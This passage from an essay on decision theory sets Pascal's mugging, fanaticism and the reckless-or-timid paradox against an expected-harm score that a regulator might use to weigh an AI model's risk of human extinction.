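Philosophers have asked more generally whether a tiny chance of something enormous should ever determine a decision. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims magical powers and promises a reward. Pascal puts his chance of getting it at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 happy days against the loss of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

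The trick works because the mugger names the prize after hearing the probability. Pascal has said he places no limit on the value of additional happy days, so some prize is always big enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, the 2007 post that named the problem, uses a threat to kill so many simulated people that the known universe doesn't have enough atoms to write out the number.

If an assessor fixes S at 8 billion deaths, a mugger can't raise the tail term by describing a worse extinction. At Pascal's probability of one in 10 quadrillion, the term is 0.0000008 deaths. It dominates model A's score only when p exceeds one in 80 million, which is 125 million times Pascal's figure. People who dismiss AI risk as a Pascal's Mugging therefore need to show that p is below that threshold, and the experts' median suggests that many informed people think it isn't.

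The reply weakens as S grows. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger wants only a £2 drink, and claims that the £2 could decide whether a vaccine prevents a deadly plague. Pascal's credence is one in a billion times one in a million, or 10⁻¹⁵. But if humanity survives, it could last another billion years with a billion people alive at a time, which is 10¹⁸ years of life. The £2 therefore buys an expected thousand years of life, and all the quantities are finite. An assessor who counts future generations in S is open to the same argument, while one who counts only people now alive would expect the £2 to save 0.000008 lives.

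Some philosophers accept fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a sufficiently large value is better than a guaranteed modest one, even though Pascal's story seems to discredit it. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that rejecting this view is worse than accepting it. According to the paper, people who reject it have to decline attractive trade-offs and either rank similar gambles inconsistently or respond absurdly to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings also have to depend on remote events that nobody can affect, including what happened in ancient Egypt.

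Two of these problems matter even when S is fixed. The threshold that gave two assessors scores of 100 and 8,900 is an example of absurd sensitivity, and the cap under which a safeguard made no difference to the score is an example of declining a good trade. The problem about ancient Egypt matters less, because it arises when an assessor caps the total harm in all of history. The badness of a new disaster then depends on how many people died in earlier ones, which doesn't happen when the cap applies to each event in a stated year.

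Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar choice through a story about the devil. You hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them your chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹, and you die that night. You are reckless if you accept every trade, and timid if at some point you refuse a vastly larger prize because of a tiny loss of probability. The only other option is to deny that a series of improvements ends in something better.

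The same paradox applies to harms, but only for a few steps, because the population is finite. If we start with one certain death, and each step multiplies the deaths by ten while lowering the probability by 0.1%, ten steps are enough to kill everyone alive, and the probability is still 99%. Reaching a one in 10 million chance of extinction in ten steps would require each step to cut the probability to about a fifth of its previous value. Someone who thinks each of these steps makes matters worse must conclude that this chance of extinction is worse than one certain death. But rejecting one of these steps is much easier than rejecting one of the devil's, because the loss of probability is no longer tiny.

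The most troubling results in this debate arise only with even larger stakes. Jacob Barrett objects in *In Defence of Moderation* that, under fanaticism, any chance of infinite value is better than any finite certainty, so a fanatic should spend all their time looking for such chances. That conclusion doesn't follow from a score that counts deaths among 8 billion people, because its stakes are finite.

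Someone can therefore reject fanaticism and still include extinction in the sum. People wear seatbelts to reduce a small risk of death, and few would call them fanatical. But *Some thoughts on fanaticism* warns against inferring from this that a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff justifies any sacrifice. Wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort, and the wearer can look up how often drivers crash. The regulator who rejects model A at a p of one in a million gives up 4,900 lives a year because of a probability that another competent assessor might put a thousand times lower.

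The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and imprecise probabilities as separate challenges to expected utility theory. An expected-harm score avoids the problem of unbounded value because S is fixed at 8 billion, but it still faces the problem of imprecise probabilities. Philosophers who discuss Pascal's mugging usually take Pascal's probability as given and ask what he should do, whereas the assessors of model A can't agree on the probability.
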